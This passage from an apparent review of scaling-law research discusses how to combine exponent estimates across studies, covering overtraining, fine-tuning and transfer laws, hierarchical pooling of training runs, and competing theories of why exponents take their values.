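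Porian and colleagues also tuned the optimizer while keeping Kaplan's warmup and counting, which gave an exponent of 0.717, close to Kaplan's adjusted 0.73. Applying tuning first lowers the exponent from 0.835 to 0.717, a drop of 0.118. Tuning accounts for 22, 31 or 35 percent of the total gap, depending on which of the three comparisons a reviewer uses.

A simple calculation shows why contributions needn't add up. Leaving out the last layer stretches the range of Porian's model sizes by a factor of about 1.5 on a logarithmic scale. In the Chinchilla form, a stretch by a factor s divides α by s, which changes the allocation exponent from a to

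s·a / (1 − a + s·a).

With s = 1.5, the same counting error raises an exponent of 0.50 by 0.10, to 0.60, but an exponent of 0.70 by only 0.08, to 0.78, so its contribution depends on which other errors are still present. The formula is only a rough guide here, since the measured effect of the last layer was larger than it predicts.

In a regression, such dependence appears as an interaction, an extra coefficient for two corrections made together. The 0.717 setup allows one such estimate. Adding the RefinedWeb effects without an interaction gives 0.835 − 0.105 = 0.730, so the interaction between tuning and the other two corrections is just 0.013. The team never shortened the warmup while leaving the last layer out, so the effect of the order of these two corrections is untested. Four yes-or-no corrections have 16 combinations, and the team ran six of them on RefinedWeb. Adding the effects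 predicts 0.466 for a tuned optimizer with matched decay, but the team did not test this prediction.

According to the embedding-count explanation, a difference in counting parameters accounts for nearly all of the gap between Hoffmann's exponent and Kaplan's adjusted one. Miscounting matters more for small models, and Kaplan's smallest models were far smaller than Porian's. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the shares of the gap Porian attributes to each cause also apply to Kaplan's original study.

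### Comparisons across papers

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's papers differ in at least eight ways, so in a regression on those two papers alone, any set of coefficients that adds up to the gap between their estimates fits perfectly. Adding papers helps only if their features vary separately, and they often don't, because teams tend to copy a training recipe as a whole.

In a controlled reproduction, whatever stays fixed cancels out of the comparison, even if nobody recorded it. A quirk in Porian's training code would affect two neighbouring rows in much the same way, but in a comparison between laboratories the same quirk would look like an effect of the moderator.

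Comparing results across papers can easily mislead. DeepSeek's team found an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2, higher than on its main dataset, and attributed the difference to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues trained on the same dataset and got 0.518, close to their RefinedWeb result. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text. Hu and colleagues recommended far more tokens per parameter than Hoffmann and colleagues did, and attributed the difference to improvements in model design. But Porian's models included most of the same improvements and still gave results close to Hoffmann's law.

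Agreement across papers can also mislead. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of 0.575 for transformers with matched cosine decay, and took its closeness to Porian's 0.571 as validation of their method. But the two numbers may agree for different reasons. Beck and colleagues used mostly larger budgets, at 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^20 operations, and included the compute for attention over much longer inputs. Porian and colleagues expect poor tuning to matter less at larger scale, so the larger budgets should have brought the exponent closer to 0.5.

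### Limits of the regression

Cochrane generally advises against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies. Porian's ten rows count as one study, and the earlier pool of compute-optimal estimates came from only three independent teams. A regression across teams could at best test one moderator, chosen in advance. It's better to use the effects from the controlled experiment to correct or exclude other studies.

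Even then, the coefficients apply only to Porian's range of model sizes. They shrink with scale, as the correction for embeddings does, because the last layer is a negligible part of a 100-billion-parameter model and a fixed warmup becomes a smaller share of the run as runs get longer.

The variation between studies can also depend on the regime. Badly tuned studies can go wrong in many ways, so their exponents should scatter more than those of well-tuned ones. An ordinary meta-regression uses one τ for both groups. Nakagawa and colleagues describe a location-scale model, which adds a second equation for the spread:

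ln τ_i = c₀ + c₁·untuned_i.

Suppose τ is 0.02 for tuned studies and 0.12 for untuned ones, with equal numbers of each. A single τ would be about 0.09. The range expected to hold 95 percent of tuned studies would then extend about 0.17 either side of the mean, instead of the correct 0.04. The second equation fixes this but needs more studies than the first, and scaling research doesn't have enough yet. Until it does, reviewers can analyse tuned studies separately and leave the others out of the prediction interval.

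### Overtrained models

Developers often train small models far beyond 20 tokens per parameter because they are cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists about 143 tokens per parameter for Llama 7B, 286 for Llama 2 7B and 1,875 for Llama 3 8B.

Training a small model on more data than Hoffmann's law recommends may be worthwhile if the budget covers using the model as well as training it. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) considered models that answer each question several times and succeed if any answer is right. With a fixed budget for answering, a model one hundredth the size gets 100 times as many attempts. Using 106 models, some of them from Porian's experiment, they found that the best models were much smaller and far more heavily trained than Hoffmann's law recommends. All the models had under a billion parameters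 and were tested on simple tasks, so the result may not extend to large models. Because these optima also depend on the compute used for answering, they do not belong in a pool of estimates based on training compute alone.

Overtrained runs can still help estimate how loss falls with compute. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text collections. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, reducible loss followed a straight line at each ratio from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter, and the lines were nearly parallel.

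The Chinchilla form predicts this pattern if α and β are equal. Write M for the number of tokens per parameter. Then N = √(C/(6M)) and D = √(CM/6), and substituting these gives

L = E + 6^γ·(A·M^γ + B·M^(−γ))·C^(−γ), with γ = α/2.

The ratio M changes the coefficient of C^(−γ) but not the exponent. If α and β differ, the exponent is exactly constant only when M stays at a fixed multiple of the optimal ratio, which changes with compute. With the refitted Chinchilla exponents, this variation is small, since the slope at any fixed ratio is between 0.174 and 0.183.

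Gadre and colleagues' fit for one collection, RedPajama, shows the size of the shift:

L = 1.84 + (212·M^0.136 + 367·M^(−0.136))·C^(−0.136).

Going from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter raises the reducible loss by 18 percent at the same compute. With 3.3 times the compute, a developer could train a model at 640 tokens per parameter that matches the loss of the model trained at 20, with about a third of the parameters.

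A meta-analysis can pool γ from a study at 320 tokens per parameter with γ from a study at 20, provided both studies subtract a credible irreducible loss. Comparing their loss levels requires a moderator for M, the number of tokens per parameter. Such fits are also a poor source for the optimal ratio. Gadre and colleagues fitted their law only to runs with at least 20 tokens per parameter, and it put the optimum between 3 and 7, although their own runs at 5 fell off the trend.

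Beck and colleagues repeated the test with transformers and with xLSTM, an architecture whose compute grows linearly with input length. The exponent stayed between 0.047 and 0.050 for transformers trained on 22 to 550 tokens per parameter, and was 0.046 or 0.047 for xLSTM at up to 1,100 tokens per parameter. These fits had no irreducible loss term, so a reviewer can't average them with Gadre's values of 0.121 to 0.136. *InfoLaw* (2026), which models training on text of mixed quality, also reports nearly parallel curves at two degrees of overtraining.

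### Where the pattern breaks down

Gadre and colleagues used five small runs to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. Their prediction was within 0.7 percent on their standard test text. On test text from the training collection, the error was 15.4 percent because the model did better than predicted. They suspect the model had seen near-duplicates of that text. Errors were also often high on computer code, which the training text mostly lacked.

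Newer studies cast doubt on the Chinchilla formula, which adds separate penalties for model size and data. This implies that extra tokens lower the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau and colleagues estimated this effect directly from 404 published runs and found that larger models gained more. Ajroldi and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own runs. *Predictable Scale* (2025), the source of the 404 runs, also found that the exponent for data changes smoothly with model size.

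In one test, Videau and colleagues fitted laws to the runs that used less compute and predicted the ones that used the most. The Chinchilla form had average errors of 1.5 percent for undertrained models, 3.5 percent near the optimum and 1.9 percent for overtrained ones. Separate power laws for each token-to-parameter ratio had lower errors in every group, from 0.8 to 1.3 percent. Reviewers can therefore trust the trend at a given ratio more than a Chinchilla fit that covers all ratios.

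The law that raises the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power fits both teams' data better. Both formulas give parallel lines when α and β are equal, so parallel lines can't show which formula is right. With Ajroldi and colleagues' coefficients, where α and β differ, the exponent of reducible loss at 10^20 operations is about 0.085 at 20 tokens per parameter and 0.094 at 640. The lines are therefore nearly parallel, but an analysis that pools estimates from both ratios should allow for a difference of this size.

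The choice of formula matters more for the allocation exponent. The table gives the values implied by the published coefficients.

| Training runs | Chinchilla form | With the fitted power |
|---|---|---|
| *Predictable Scale* | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Videau and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.42 |

With the Chinchilla form, the three sets of runs give almost identical exponents. With the better-fitting law, the exponents range from 0.42 to 0.55, which means model size grows 18- to 45-fold when compute grows 1,000-fold. Videau and colleagues also estimated the trend in the first set without assuming either formula, and their result corresponds to an exponent of about 0.57. The close agreement in the middle column may therefore come partly from fitting the same unsuitable formula to different data. If so, true exponents vary even among well-tuned studies, and the earlier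 estimate of zero heterogeneity was too low. On the original Chinchilla runs, however, the two laws are about equally accurate, so the refitted exponent of 0.513 depends less on which law is used.

There is little evidence either way at the most extreme ratios. Llama 3's 1,875 tokens per parameter is about three times the highest ratio Gadre and colleagues tested. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) enlarged a pretrained 15-million-parameter model and continued training it to roughly 2,000 tokens per parameter. The paper's scaling law predicted that models with less initial training would eventually overtake those with more, but the results were too noisy to show whether they did.

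## Fine-tuning and pretraining estimates

All the exponents pooled so far describe models trained from scratch. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as legal documents or translated sentences. Papers also report scaling exponents for fine-tuning, often with the same symbols, but a fine-tuning exponent is a different quantity from a pretraining exponent.

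In the Chinchilla form, β describes how quickly loss falls with more data when a model starts with random parameters and is trained on the same kind of text it is tested on, whereas a fine-tuning exponent describes how much specialised data improves a model that is already pretrained. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on 300,000 to 30 million tokens from each of 12 text collections. The exponent for fine-tuning data ranged from 0.01 on web pages to 0.19 on mathematics problems. Its average was 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 0.366 for β in the refitted Chinchilla law. Ten times more fine-tuning data lowers the reducible loss by 2 percent if the exponent is 0.01 and by 35 percent if it is 0.19.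 The models had already been trained on a great deal of text similar to the web pages, so the low exponent there doesn't mean that web pages are poor training data.

Fine-tuning sets are usually so small that the model trains on them many times and starts to memorise them. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) notes that earlier laws for fine-tuned search models assumed each example appears only once, so they can't predict this overfitting. The range of dataset sizes also affects the estimates. *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024) fine-tuned 30 models on 200 to 1.6 million examples and found that the loss follows a power law only after an initial phase. The paper's formula adds a "pre-learned data size" to account for what the model had already learned. A study that uses only small datasets can therefore get a different exponent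 from one that uses large datasets, even for the same model and task.

### Measuring transfer in units of data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much data pretraining is worth. They trained some models on Python code from scratch and others after pretraining on ordinary text. They then asked how much extra code a from-scratch model of the same size would need to match the fine-tuned one. This amount, the effective data transferred, followed

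D_T = k·D_F^α·N^β,

where D_F is the size of the fine-tuning set in characters and N excludes embeddings. For transfer from text to Python, k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. A model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python gets

D_T = 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters,

or about 475 times its fine-tuning set. The team's measured curves put the ratio for this example at roughly 1,000, so the formula is off by a factor of about two. With ten times as much Python, the formula's ratio drops to 72.

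These exponents aren't loss exponents. If loss on code fell with data at Kaplan's exponent of 0.095, an α of 0.18 would correspond to a loss exponent of 0.017. But the team couldn't rely on this conversion, because Kaplan's formula fit the from-scratch Python runs too poorly.

The law also covers only small fine-tuning sets. With more than 100 million characters of Python, the smallest pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch, an effect the team called ossification. The formula has no term for the amount of pretraining data, so it can't predict the effect of more pretraining.

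### The transfer gap

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, added the amount of pretraining as a variable. Barnett took 15 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned each on 10 to 1,100 tokens from five datasets, and fitted

L(p,f) = (A·p^(−α) + G)·f^(−β) + E.

Here p is the number of pretraining steps, each about 2.1 million tokens, and f is the number of fine-tuning tokens. As p grows, A·p^(−α) approaches zero but G·f^(−β) remains. G, the transfer gap, sets the part of the loss that more pretraining can't remove and only more fine-tuning data can reduce.

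The gap was 2.57 for an invented encyclopedia of a fantasy world and 0.17 for recent mathematics papers. For the genome of a house cat it was only 0.55, although DNA is very different from the text in the pretraining data. Barnett attributes this to the genome having little structure for a model to learn, so its irreducible loss is high and the model can't improve much. A small gap can therefore mean either that pretraining transfers well or that there is little to learn from the task.

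### The multiplicative law and later tests

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, proposed a simpler law with no gap:

L = A/(X^α·D_f^β) + E.

D_f is the size of the fine-tuning set, and X is either the model size or the amount of pretraining data. Because the two factors multiply, a larger fine-tuning set reduces the benefit of more pretraining, which it wouldn't do in an additive law like Chinchilla's.

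| Task, with all parameters fine-tuned | Exponent for model size | Exponent for pretraining data | Exponent for fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| English–Chinese translation | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Summaries in four languages | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.087 |

The evidence for the multiplicative law is weaker for pretraining data than for model size. On English–German translation, when model size varied, the average error on held-out runs was 0.0048 for the multiplicative law and 0.0079 for the additive one. When pretraining data varied, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.0068 and 0.0069. On summarization, the additive law predicted the effect of pretraining data slightly better. The pretraining experiments used a single model size, 1 billion parameters, and covered only 84 to 283 billion tokens.

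Bethune and colleagues also found that the multiplicative law fitted better, with an average error of 0.89 percent compared with 1.36 percent for an additive law. But they gave every model 100 pretraining tokens per parameter, so their runs can't separate the effect of model size from that of pretraining data.

*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* compares the competing forms most directly, using a second stage of training on code or mathematics, or on the original text after enlarging the model. The best law multiplies the two stages and adds an interaction:

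L = A·D₁^(−α₁)·D₂^(−α₂ + α₃·ln D₁) + E,

where D₁ and D₂ are the tokens in the first and second stages. It had the lowest prediction error in all eight settings. For code, the error was 0.0016, compared with 0.0021 without the interaction, 0.0022 for Barnett's form and 0.0039 for the additive form. The second stage used far more data than ordinary fine-tuning, so the ranking may not hold for small datasets.

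Work from 2026 hasn't settled the question. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) fits a law in model size, general tokens and specialised tokens, and the law closely predicted the loss of models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) mixes the specialised data into pretraining and finds that the change in loss from later fine-tuning varies predictably with the number of pretraining tokens. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) had too few points to fit a law. It also notes that some studies count fine-tuning data in examples and others in tokens, so a reviewer would have to put the counts in the same unit before comparing the studies.

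### When an exponent is unusable

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, fitted an additive law to image classifiers, with separate penalties for pretraining data, model size and fine-tuning data. For cross-entropy loss, the model-size exponents on four datasets were 0.854, 0.815, 0.865 and 25.435. Their plain average is 7.0, which is far from all four values.

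The models had 2.5 to 38 million parameters. An exponent of 25.435 would shrink the model-size penalty by a factor of about 10^30 over that range. The fitted penalty is so close to zero even for the smallest model that changing the exponent to 20 or 30 would hardly affect any predicted loss. The runs therefore provide almost no information about this exponent. The team tested only four model sizes, which makes an unreliable estimate like this more likely.

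Another model-size exponent, for error rate on the TinyImageNet dataset, is 5.086 in the paper's table but −5.086 in its text. A positive exponent would mean that larger models make fewer errors, and a negative one that they make more. The discrepancy may be a misprint, but the paper also reports that larger models sometimes did worse, so a reviewer can't assume that the positive value is right.

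A reviewer can't weight these estimates without standard errors, and dropping only the ones that look absurd would leave others produced by the same unstable procedure. It would be better to go back to the runs and compute the change in loss over a stated range of model sizes, with a bootstrap interval, because that change stays finite and interpretable even when the exponent is meaningless.

### Three ways to combine the evidence

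Suppose a developer has a fixed fine-tuning set for a specialised task and wants to know how much ten times more pretraining data would lower the loss. A reviewer could pool the pretraining and fine-tuning exponents separately, pool them together with a moderator, or fit a joint model in which the fine-tuning law includes the amount of pretraining data as a variable.

**Separate pools** require only that the studies within each pool measure the same quantity. The pretraining pool implies that ten times more data removes 57 percent of the data penalty, but that penalty is measured on general text. The fine-tuning pool predicts the benefit of additional specialised data, which the developer doesn't have. A narrower pool could contain only exponents for pretraining data measured after fine-tuning. Zhang's three values average 0.163, which implies that ten times more pretraining data reduces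 reducible loss by 31 percent. Treating the values as exact and independent gives a prediction interval for the exponent of −0.09 to 0.41, so more pretraining data could still do harm. The values also come from one team, and two of the three tasks share the same pretrained models.

**One pool with a moderator** means running a meta-regression on all the estimates, with fine-tuning as the moderator. This assumes that fine-tuning shifts an otherwise comparable exponent by a constant amount, and that true values vary equally in both groups. The exponent is 0.366 for pretraining and Bethune's average for fine-tuning is 0.07, so the shift is about −0.30. That number summarises the difference between the groups but doesn't account for how much pretraining each fine-tuned model had, so the regression can't answer the developer's question.

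A moderator is more useful within a pool of fine-tuning estimates. In Zhang's experiments, the exponent for fine-tuning data was 0.087 to 0.15 with full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, and 0.025 to 0.081 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

**A joint model** assumes that one formula describes both stages and that the runs vary them separately. In Barnett's law, ten times more pretraining lowers the loss by

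A·p^(−α)·(1 − 10^(−α))·f^(−β).

Increasing pretraining from 30 to 300 billion tokens, with 1,100 fine-tuning tokens, gives 0.525 × 0.755 × 0.328, or 0.13 nats, for emails from the energy company Enron. The last column of the table extrapolates beyond Barnett's data.

| Dataset | Transfer gap | Fall in loss, 30 to 300 billion tokens | Fall in loss, 300 billion to 3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented encyclopedia | 2.57 | 0.091 | 0.017 |
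| Mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.125 | 0.022 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.139 | 0.033 |
| Enron emails | 0.60 | 0.130 | 0.032 |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

The drop in loss from 30 to 300 billion tokens ranges from 6 percent of reducible loss for the genome to 48 percent for the mathematics papers.

The answer also depends heavily on whether the law includes a gap. If a team fitted a power law without a gap to Barnett's Enron curve using only the range Zhang's team measured, 84 to 283 billion tokens, the exponent would be about 0.15. That looks consistent with Zhang's 0.11 to 0.21, but the fitted law predicts a further fall of 0.07 nats by 3 trillion tokens, twice as much as the law with the gap does. Exponents that agree over a narrow range are therefore weak support for a forecast far beyond it.

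Barnett's numbers come from one model and fine-tuning sets of at most 1,100 tokens, much less than most developers have. Under the interaction law, the benefit of pretraining can disappear with larger sets. Ten times as much first-stage data multiplies the law's reducible loss by 10^(−α₁ + α₃·ln D₂), which exceeds 1 once D₂ is large enough.

Other experiments suggest that extra pretraining can hurt performance even with ordinary fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, after fine-tuning each to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on the instruction-following test than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had performed better before fine-tuning. The checkpoints came from a single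 run and differed in learning rate, which may have contributed to the gap. But in controlled experiments with much smaller models, long pretraining eventually raised the loss on two of six fine-tuning tasks, even after the team tuned the learning rate. The team saw no such decline in models with 7 billion parameters pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Barnett's and Zhang's laws can't represent a reversal if their pretraining exponents are positive.

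Of the three models, only the joint model uses the comparison relevant to the developer's question, but it needs runs that vary pretraining data and fine-tuning data separately at a fixed model size. If such runs exist for a similar task, a reviewer should fit several joint forms and report the predicted change in loss under each. Otherwise, the reviewer should keep the pools separate and leave the question unanswered, because a pretraining exponent can't replace the missing experiment.

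## Pooling raw training runs and testing for shared exponents

The methods described so far combine finished estimates, such as an exponent and its standard error. Medical reviewers sometimes instead ask the original trial teams for every patient's record and analyse all the records together, which is called individual-participant-data meta-analysis. In scaling research, the equivalent of a patient's record is a training run's model size, number of tokens and final loss.

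Pooling raw runs and combining published coefficients give nearly the same answer if every study has many well-spread runs and reports the full covariance of its coefficients. Raw runs are most useful when those conditions fail. A reviewer who has the runs can count parameters the same way in every study, apply one fitting procedure, and remove runs that appear in more than one paper. The reviewer can also refit the runs with a different formula, such as the one Videau and colleagues use. This requires the runs because a published Chinchilla exponent can't be converted into the exponent that formula would have given.

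### A hierarchical Chinchilla model

A hierarchical model fits all the studies at once but lets them differ. For run i in study j, the predicted loss is

L_ij = E_j + A_j/N_ij^α_j + B_j/D_ij^β_j,

and each study's exponents come from a common distribution:

(α_j, β_j) ~ N((μ_α, μ_β), T).

Each study j has its own E_j, A_j and B_j because these depend on its text and tokenizer. They also absorb any difference in loss units, so the reviewer has to convert only the parameter counts. The model estimates a separate variance for each study's measured losses around the prediction.

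T is the matrix of variation between studies, as in the random-effects model for pairs of exponents. If T is zero, all studies have the same exponents, which is complete pooling. If T is very large, each study's exponents depend only on its own runs. Estimating T from the data usually gives a result between these two extremes, called partial pooling.

### How far an estimate moves

Suppose that β averages 0.35 across studies, with a standard deviation τ of 0.04. A study's own estimate, with standard error s, gets the weight τ²/(τ² + s²), and the common mean gets the rest. The table applies these weights to three invented studies.

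| Study | Own β | Standard error | Weight on own β | Partially pooled β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 runs, wide range | 0.37 | 0.02 | 80% | 0.366 |
| 20 runs, narrow range | 0.50 | 0.08 | 20% | 0.380 |
| 15 runs, nearly one ratio of tokens to parameters | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1% | 0.355 |

This movement toward the mean is called shrinkage. It barely changes the first study's estimate, but it moves the estimate from the third study, whose design can't identify the exponent, almost to the common value. The second study's standard error falls from 0.08 to 0.036.

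Shrinkage can change a forecast considerably. Suppose the second study measured a data penalty of 0.25 nats at 10 billion tokens. With 100 times as much data, the penalty would be 0.025 nats if β is 0.50 but 0.043 if it is 0.38.

If the reviewer shrinks β, B has to change too. In this example B is 25,000, which with β = 0.38 gives a penalty of about 4 nats at 10 billion tokens, 16 times what the study measured. It is safer to rewrite the scaling law in terms of the penalties at a typical model size and number of tokens, since the runs determine these well, and calculate A and B afterwards.

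Shrinkage also assumes there is no known reason to expect a particular study's exponent to be higher or lower than the others. If the second study had trained its models on computer code and the rest had used web pages, its steeper exponent might reflect a real difference, and the meta-analysis should include text type as a moderator.

A hierarchical fit needs a table of training runs, but not the models themselves. Each row must give N with and without embeddings, D, the final loss, the evaluation text, the training schedule and the random seed, and mark whether the team excluded the run. But most of the papers in Li and colleagues' survey didn't share their scores or checkpoints. A company that won't release its runs could still publish its coefficients and their covariance matrix to enough decimal places for a two-stage analysis.

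### Evidence from 485 models

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) compiled the largest collection of this kind for *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. It contains losses from 1.9 million training steps of 485 models in more than 40 families, where a family shares an architecture and training data. They used it to fit over 1,000 scaling laws. They call the work a meta-analysis, but they fitted the families separately and didn't estimate a distribution of exponents.

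In each test, they left out the largest models in a family, fitted the Chinchilla form to the smaller ones, and predicted the losses of the largest. Their best predictions were typically off by about 4 percent. Assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18 percent. Including early checkpoints could make the predictions much worse. For families such as OPT and Pythia, errors could exceed 15 percent with all the checkpoints, and fell to between 4 and 10 percent when they excluded checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens of training.

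In the refitted Chinchilla law at 10^21 operations, an error of 4 percent is about a fifth of the reducible loss, and lowering the loss by that much would take about 3.2 times the compute. Part of the error is unavoidable, because retraining the same architecture with another random seed can change the loss by up to 3.5 percent. That figure is probably near the top of the range, since Kaplan's team estimated the variation at below 1 percent. Because random variation in one large model can distort a fit, Choshen and colleagues recommend training at least five models, which can be small.

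They also tested whether part of a new model family's scaling law could be taken from earlier estimates. They fixed A and α at Muennighoff and colleagues' values and estimated the other coefficients from the new family, which completely pools the model-size term. For the OLMo family, checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models predicted a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1 percent. For OPT, predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37 percent when starting from an 8.7-billion-parameter model, 25 percent from 13 billion and 15 percent from 30 billion.

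Neither result is much evidence of whether α is the same everywhere. In the refitted Chinchilla law, going from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters lowers the loss by only 0.18 nats, so the law would still predict the OLMo model's loss to within 1 percent if its size term were wrong by a tenth. For an 8.7-billion-parameter model, the size term is less than 0.2 nats. Even removing it entirely couldn't cause an error of 37 percent, so most of the OPT error must come from the other terms.

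The fitted coefficients differed greatly between families, but log A rose almost linearly with α, and log B with β. Three combinations of the five coefficients accounted for 99.49 percent of their variation. Within a single fit, the errors in each coefficient and its exponent are correlated in the same way, which is another reason to model the penalties instead of A and B.

### Hierarchical models of benchmark scores and learning curves

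Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, fitted a hierarchical model to scores from over 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. Their model relates a score s to x, the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters:

s = μ + b·x + Σ(u_g + v_g·x) + e.

The sum covers the groups a score belongs to: its benchmark, the model's architecture, the contributor who submitted it, the type of post-training, and combinations of these. Each group has its own intercept u_g and slope v_g. The groups are crossed, meaning one architecture can appear with many contributors and benchmarks.

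The square of the average slope was 1.12 times the total variance of the group slopes, so the standard deviation of the slopes was about 94 percent of the average. If the slopes are normally distributed, larger models would score worse in about one context in seven.

This spread is in benchmark gains, so it can't be used as τ for pretraining exponents. The slope is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase in parameters, and it doesn't account for training tokens or irreducible loss. Benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in how much they reward instruction tuning, and these and other differences between them account for 30 percent of the slope variance. Many of the models are fine-tuned versions or mergers of the same few base models. When Hardy and colleagues estimated a general ability from the individual answers, its slope was far more stable, with a reliability of 0.97 compared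 with 0.53 for the raw scores, though they warn that the two figures aren't directly interchangeable. A meta-analyst could still use the crossed structure, for example by treating training text and research team as overlapping groups.

*Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to pretraining loss. They used a hierarchical Gaussian process, which treats each learning curve as a random variation on a shared average curve and doesn't require a formula such as Chinchilla's. Their main dataset had up to 30 small language models with different widths and depths. The method predicted the curves of models left out of the fit, and they then fitted a scaling law to the observed and predicted curves together.

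| Share of full training compute used | Predicted slope of loss against compute | Slope from all the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | −0.043 ± 0.002 | −0.056 |
| 34% | −0.052 ± 0.005 | −0.056 |
| 85% | −0.059 ± 0.006 | −0.056 |

The method saved a lot of compute, but the version that used the least compute understated its uncertainty. Its slope estimate differed from the full-data slope by more than six times the stated uncertainty. Schram and colleagues pooled curves from a single project with the same data and training code, so a reviewer can't use their results to estimate how much exponents vary between projects.

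### The case for fixed exponents

A hierarchical model estimates how much exponents vary. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore argue that for current language models they don't vary at all. In their view, only the coefficients depend on the data and architecture, and the exponents follow from three mechanisms:

- **Training time.** A model's last step, called softmax, turns its internal scores into probabilities. As the predictions become more confident, the gradients that drive learning fade, and the loss falls as training time to the power −1/3. If every step uses new text, training time grows in proportion to D.
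- **Width.** A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. The resulting error is proportional to 1/d, where d is the width.
- **Depth.** Layers make similar small corrections, and their errors partly average out. This error is proportional to 1/l, where l is the number of layers.

Together these give

L = E + B/D^(1/3) + W/d + Z/l,

where W and Z are coefficients. A model has about 12·l·d² parameters. For a fixed number of parameters, the last two terms are smallest when d/l = W/(2Z), so the best shape is the same at every size. N then grows as d³, and both terms shrink as N^(−1/3). With α = β = 1/3, the allocation exponent is 1/2 and the compute–loss exponent γ is 1/6.

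Liu and Gore tested this on the recovered Chinchilla runs and on Farseer, the 404 published runs that Videau's team also used.

| | Chinchilla runs | Farseer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs used | 235 of 245 | 324 of 404 |
| Data exponent, if free | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Size exponent, if free | 0.87 ± 0.06 (width), 0.97 ± 0.20 (depth) | 0.30 ± 0.01 (parameters) |
| E, A and B, with α = β = 1/3 | 1.76, 374 and 1,076 | 1.54, 331 and 918 |
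| Allocation exponent from compute bins | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Most of the free exponents are close to the predicted values, though Farseer's size exponent is about three standard errors below 1/3. The agreement on compute is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team found the optimum in each compute bin by fitting a curve that already assumed exponents of 1/3.

The choice of runs is a bigger concern. The theory applies only to well-trained models, so the team dropped the Chinchilla runs with the fewest tokens and the Farseer runs with the highest losses. The team chose how many to drop by minimising the average standard error of the fixed-exponent fit. This tends to remove runs that disagree with the formula, which makes the formula look better.

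Videau and colleagues kept Farseer's high-loss runs and held out the largest ones. Fitting the Chinchilla form to the remaining runs gave a data exponent of 0.24 and an E of 0.45 instead of 1.54. Their own formula raises the sum of the two penalties to a power k, so the data penalty of a very large model shrinks with an exponent of kβ = 0.41 × 0.39, or 0.16. The same collection of runs can therefore give a data exponent of 0.16, 0.24 or 0.35, depending on the formula and the runs included.

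An allocation exponent near 0.5 doesn't confirm the theory either, since any equal α and β produce it. The compute–loss exponent is a better test. The theory predicts 1/6 for this exponent and 1/3 for α and β. Gadre and colleagues' compute–loss exponents are lower, at 0.121 to 0.136, which correspond to α = β of about 0.24 to 0.27. Errors in the fitted E could explain part of the gap.

### Exponents that follow the text

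The main rival view is that the exponents come from the statistics of the training data. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta and colleagues express this as a formula. Uncertainty about the next token falls toward its limit as n^(−g) when the model sees n previous tokens, and correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−r).

A model can use a distant token only if its correlation with the next one stands out from chance. In a sample of D tokens, chance correlations are about D^(−1/2) in size, so the longest usable distance grows as D^(1/(2r)). Putting this distance into the first power law gives

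β = g/(2r).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, g = 0.325 and r = 0.88, so β is 0.185 with a standard error of 0.013. For Wikipedia articles, β is 0.141 with a standard error of 0.025. The two values differ by only 1.6 standard errors, but both are far below 1/3.

The comparison with 1/3 isn't quite fair, though, because Cagnetta and colleagues tested their prediction against the slope of the total loss, not the reducible loss. If about half the loss in their experiments was reducible, a true exponent of 1/3 would appear as roughly 0.17. Their models also made effective use of only a few tens of previous tokens. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right at different stages, with exponents that depend on the data early in training and equal 1/3 later.

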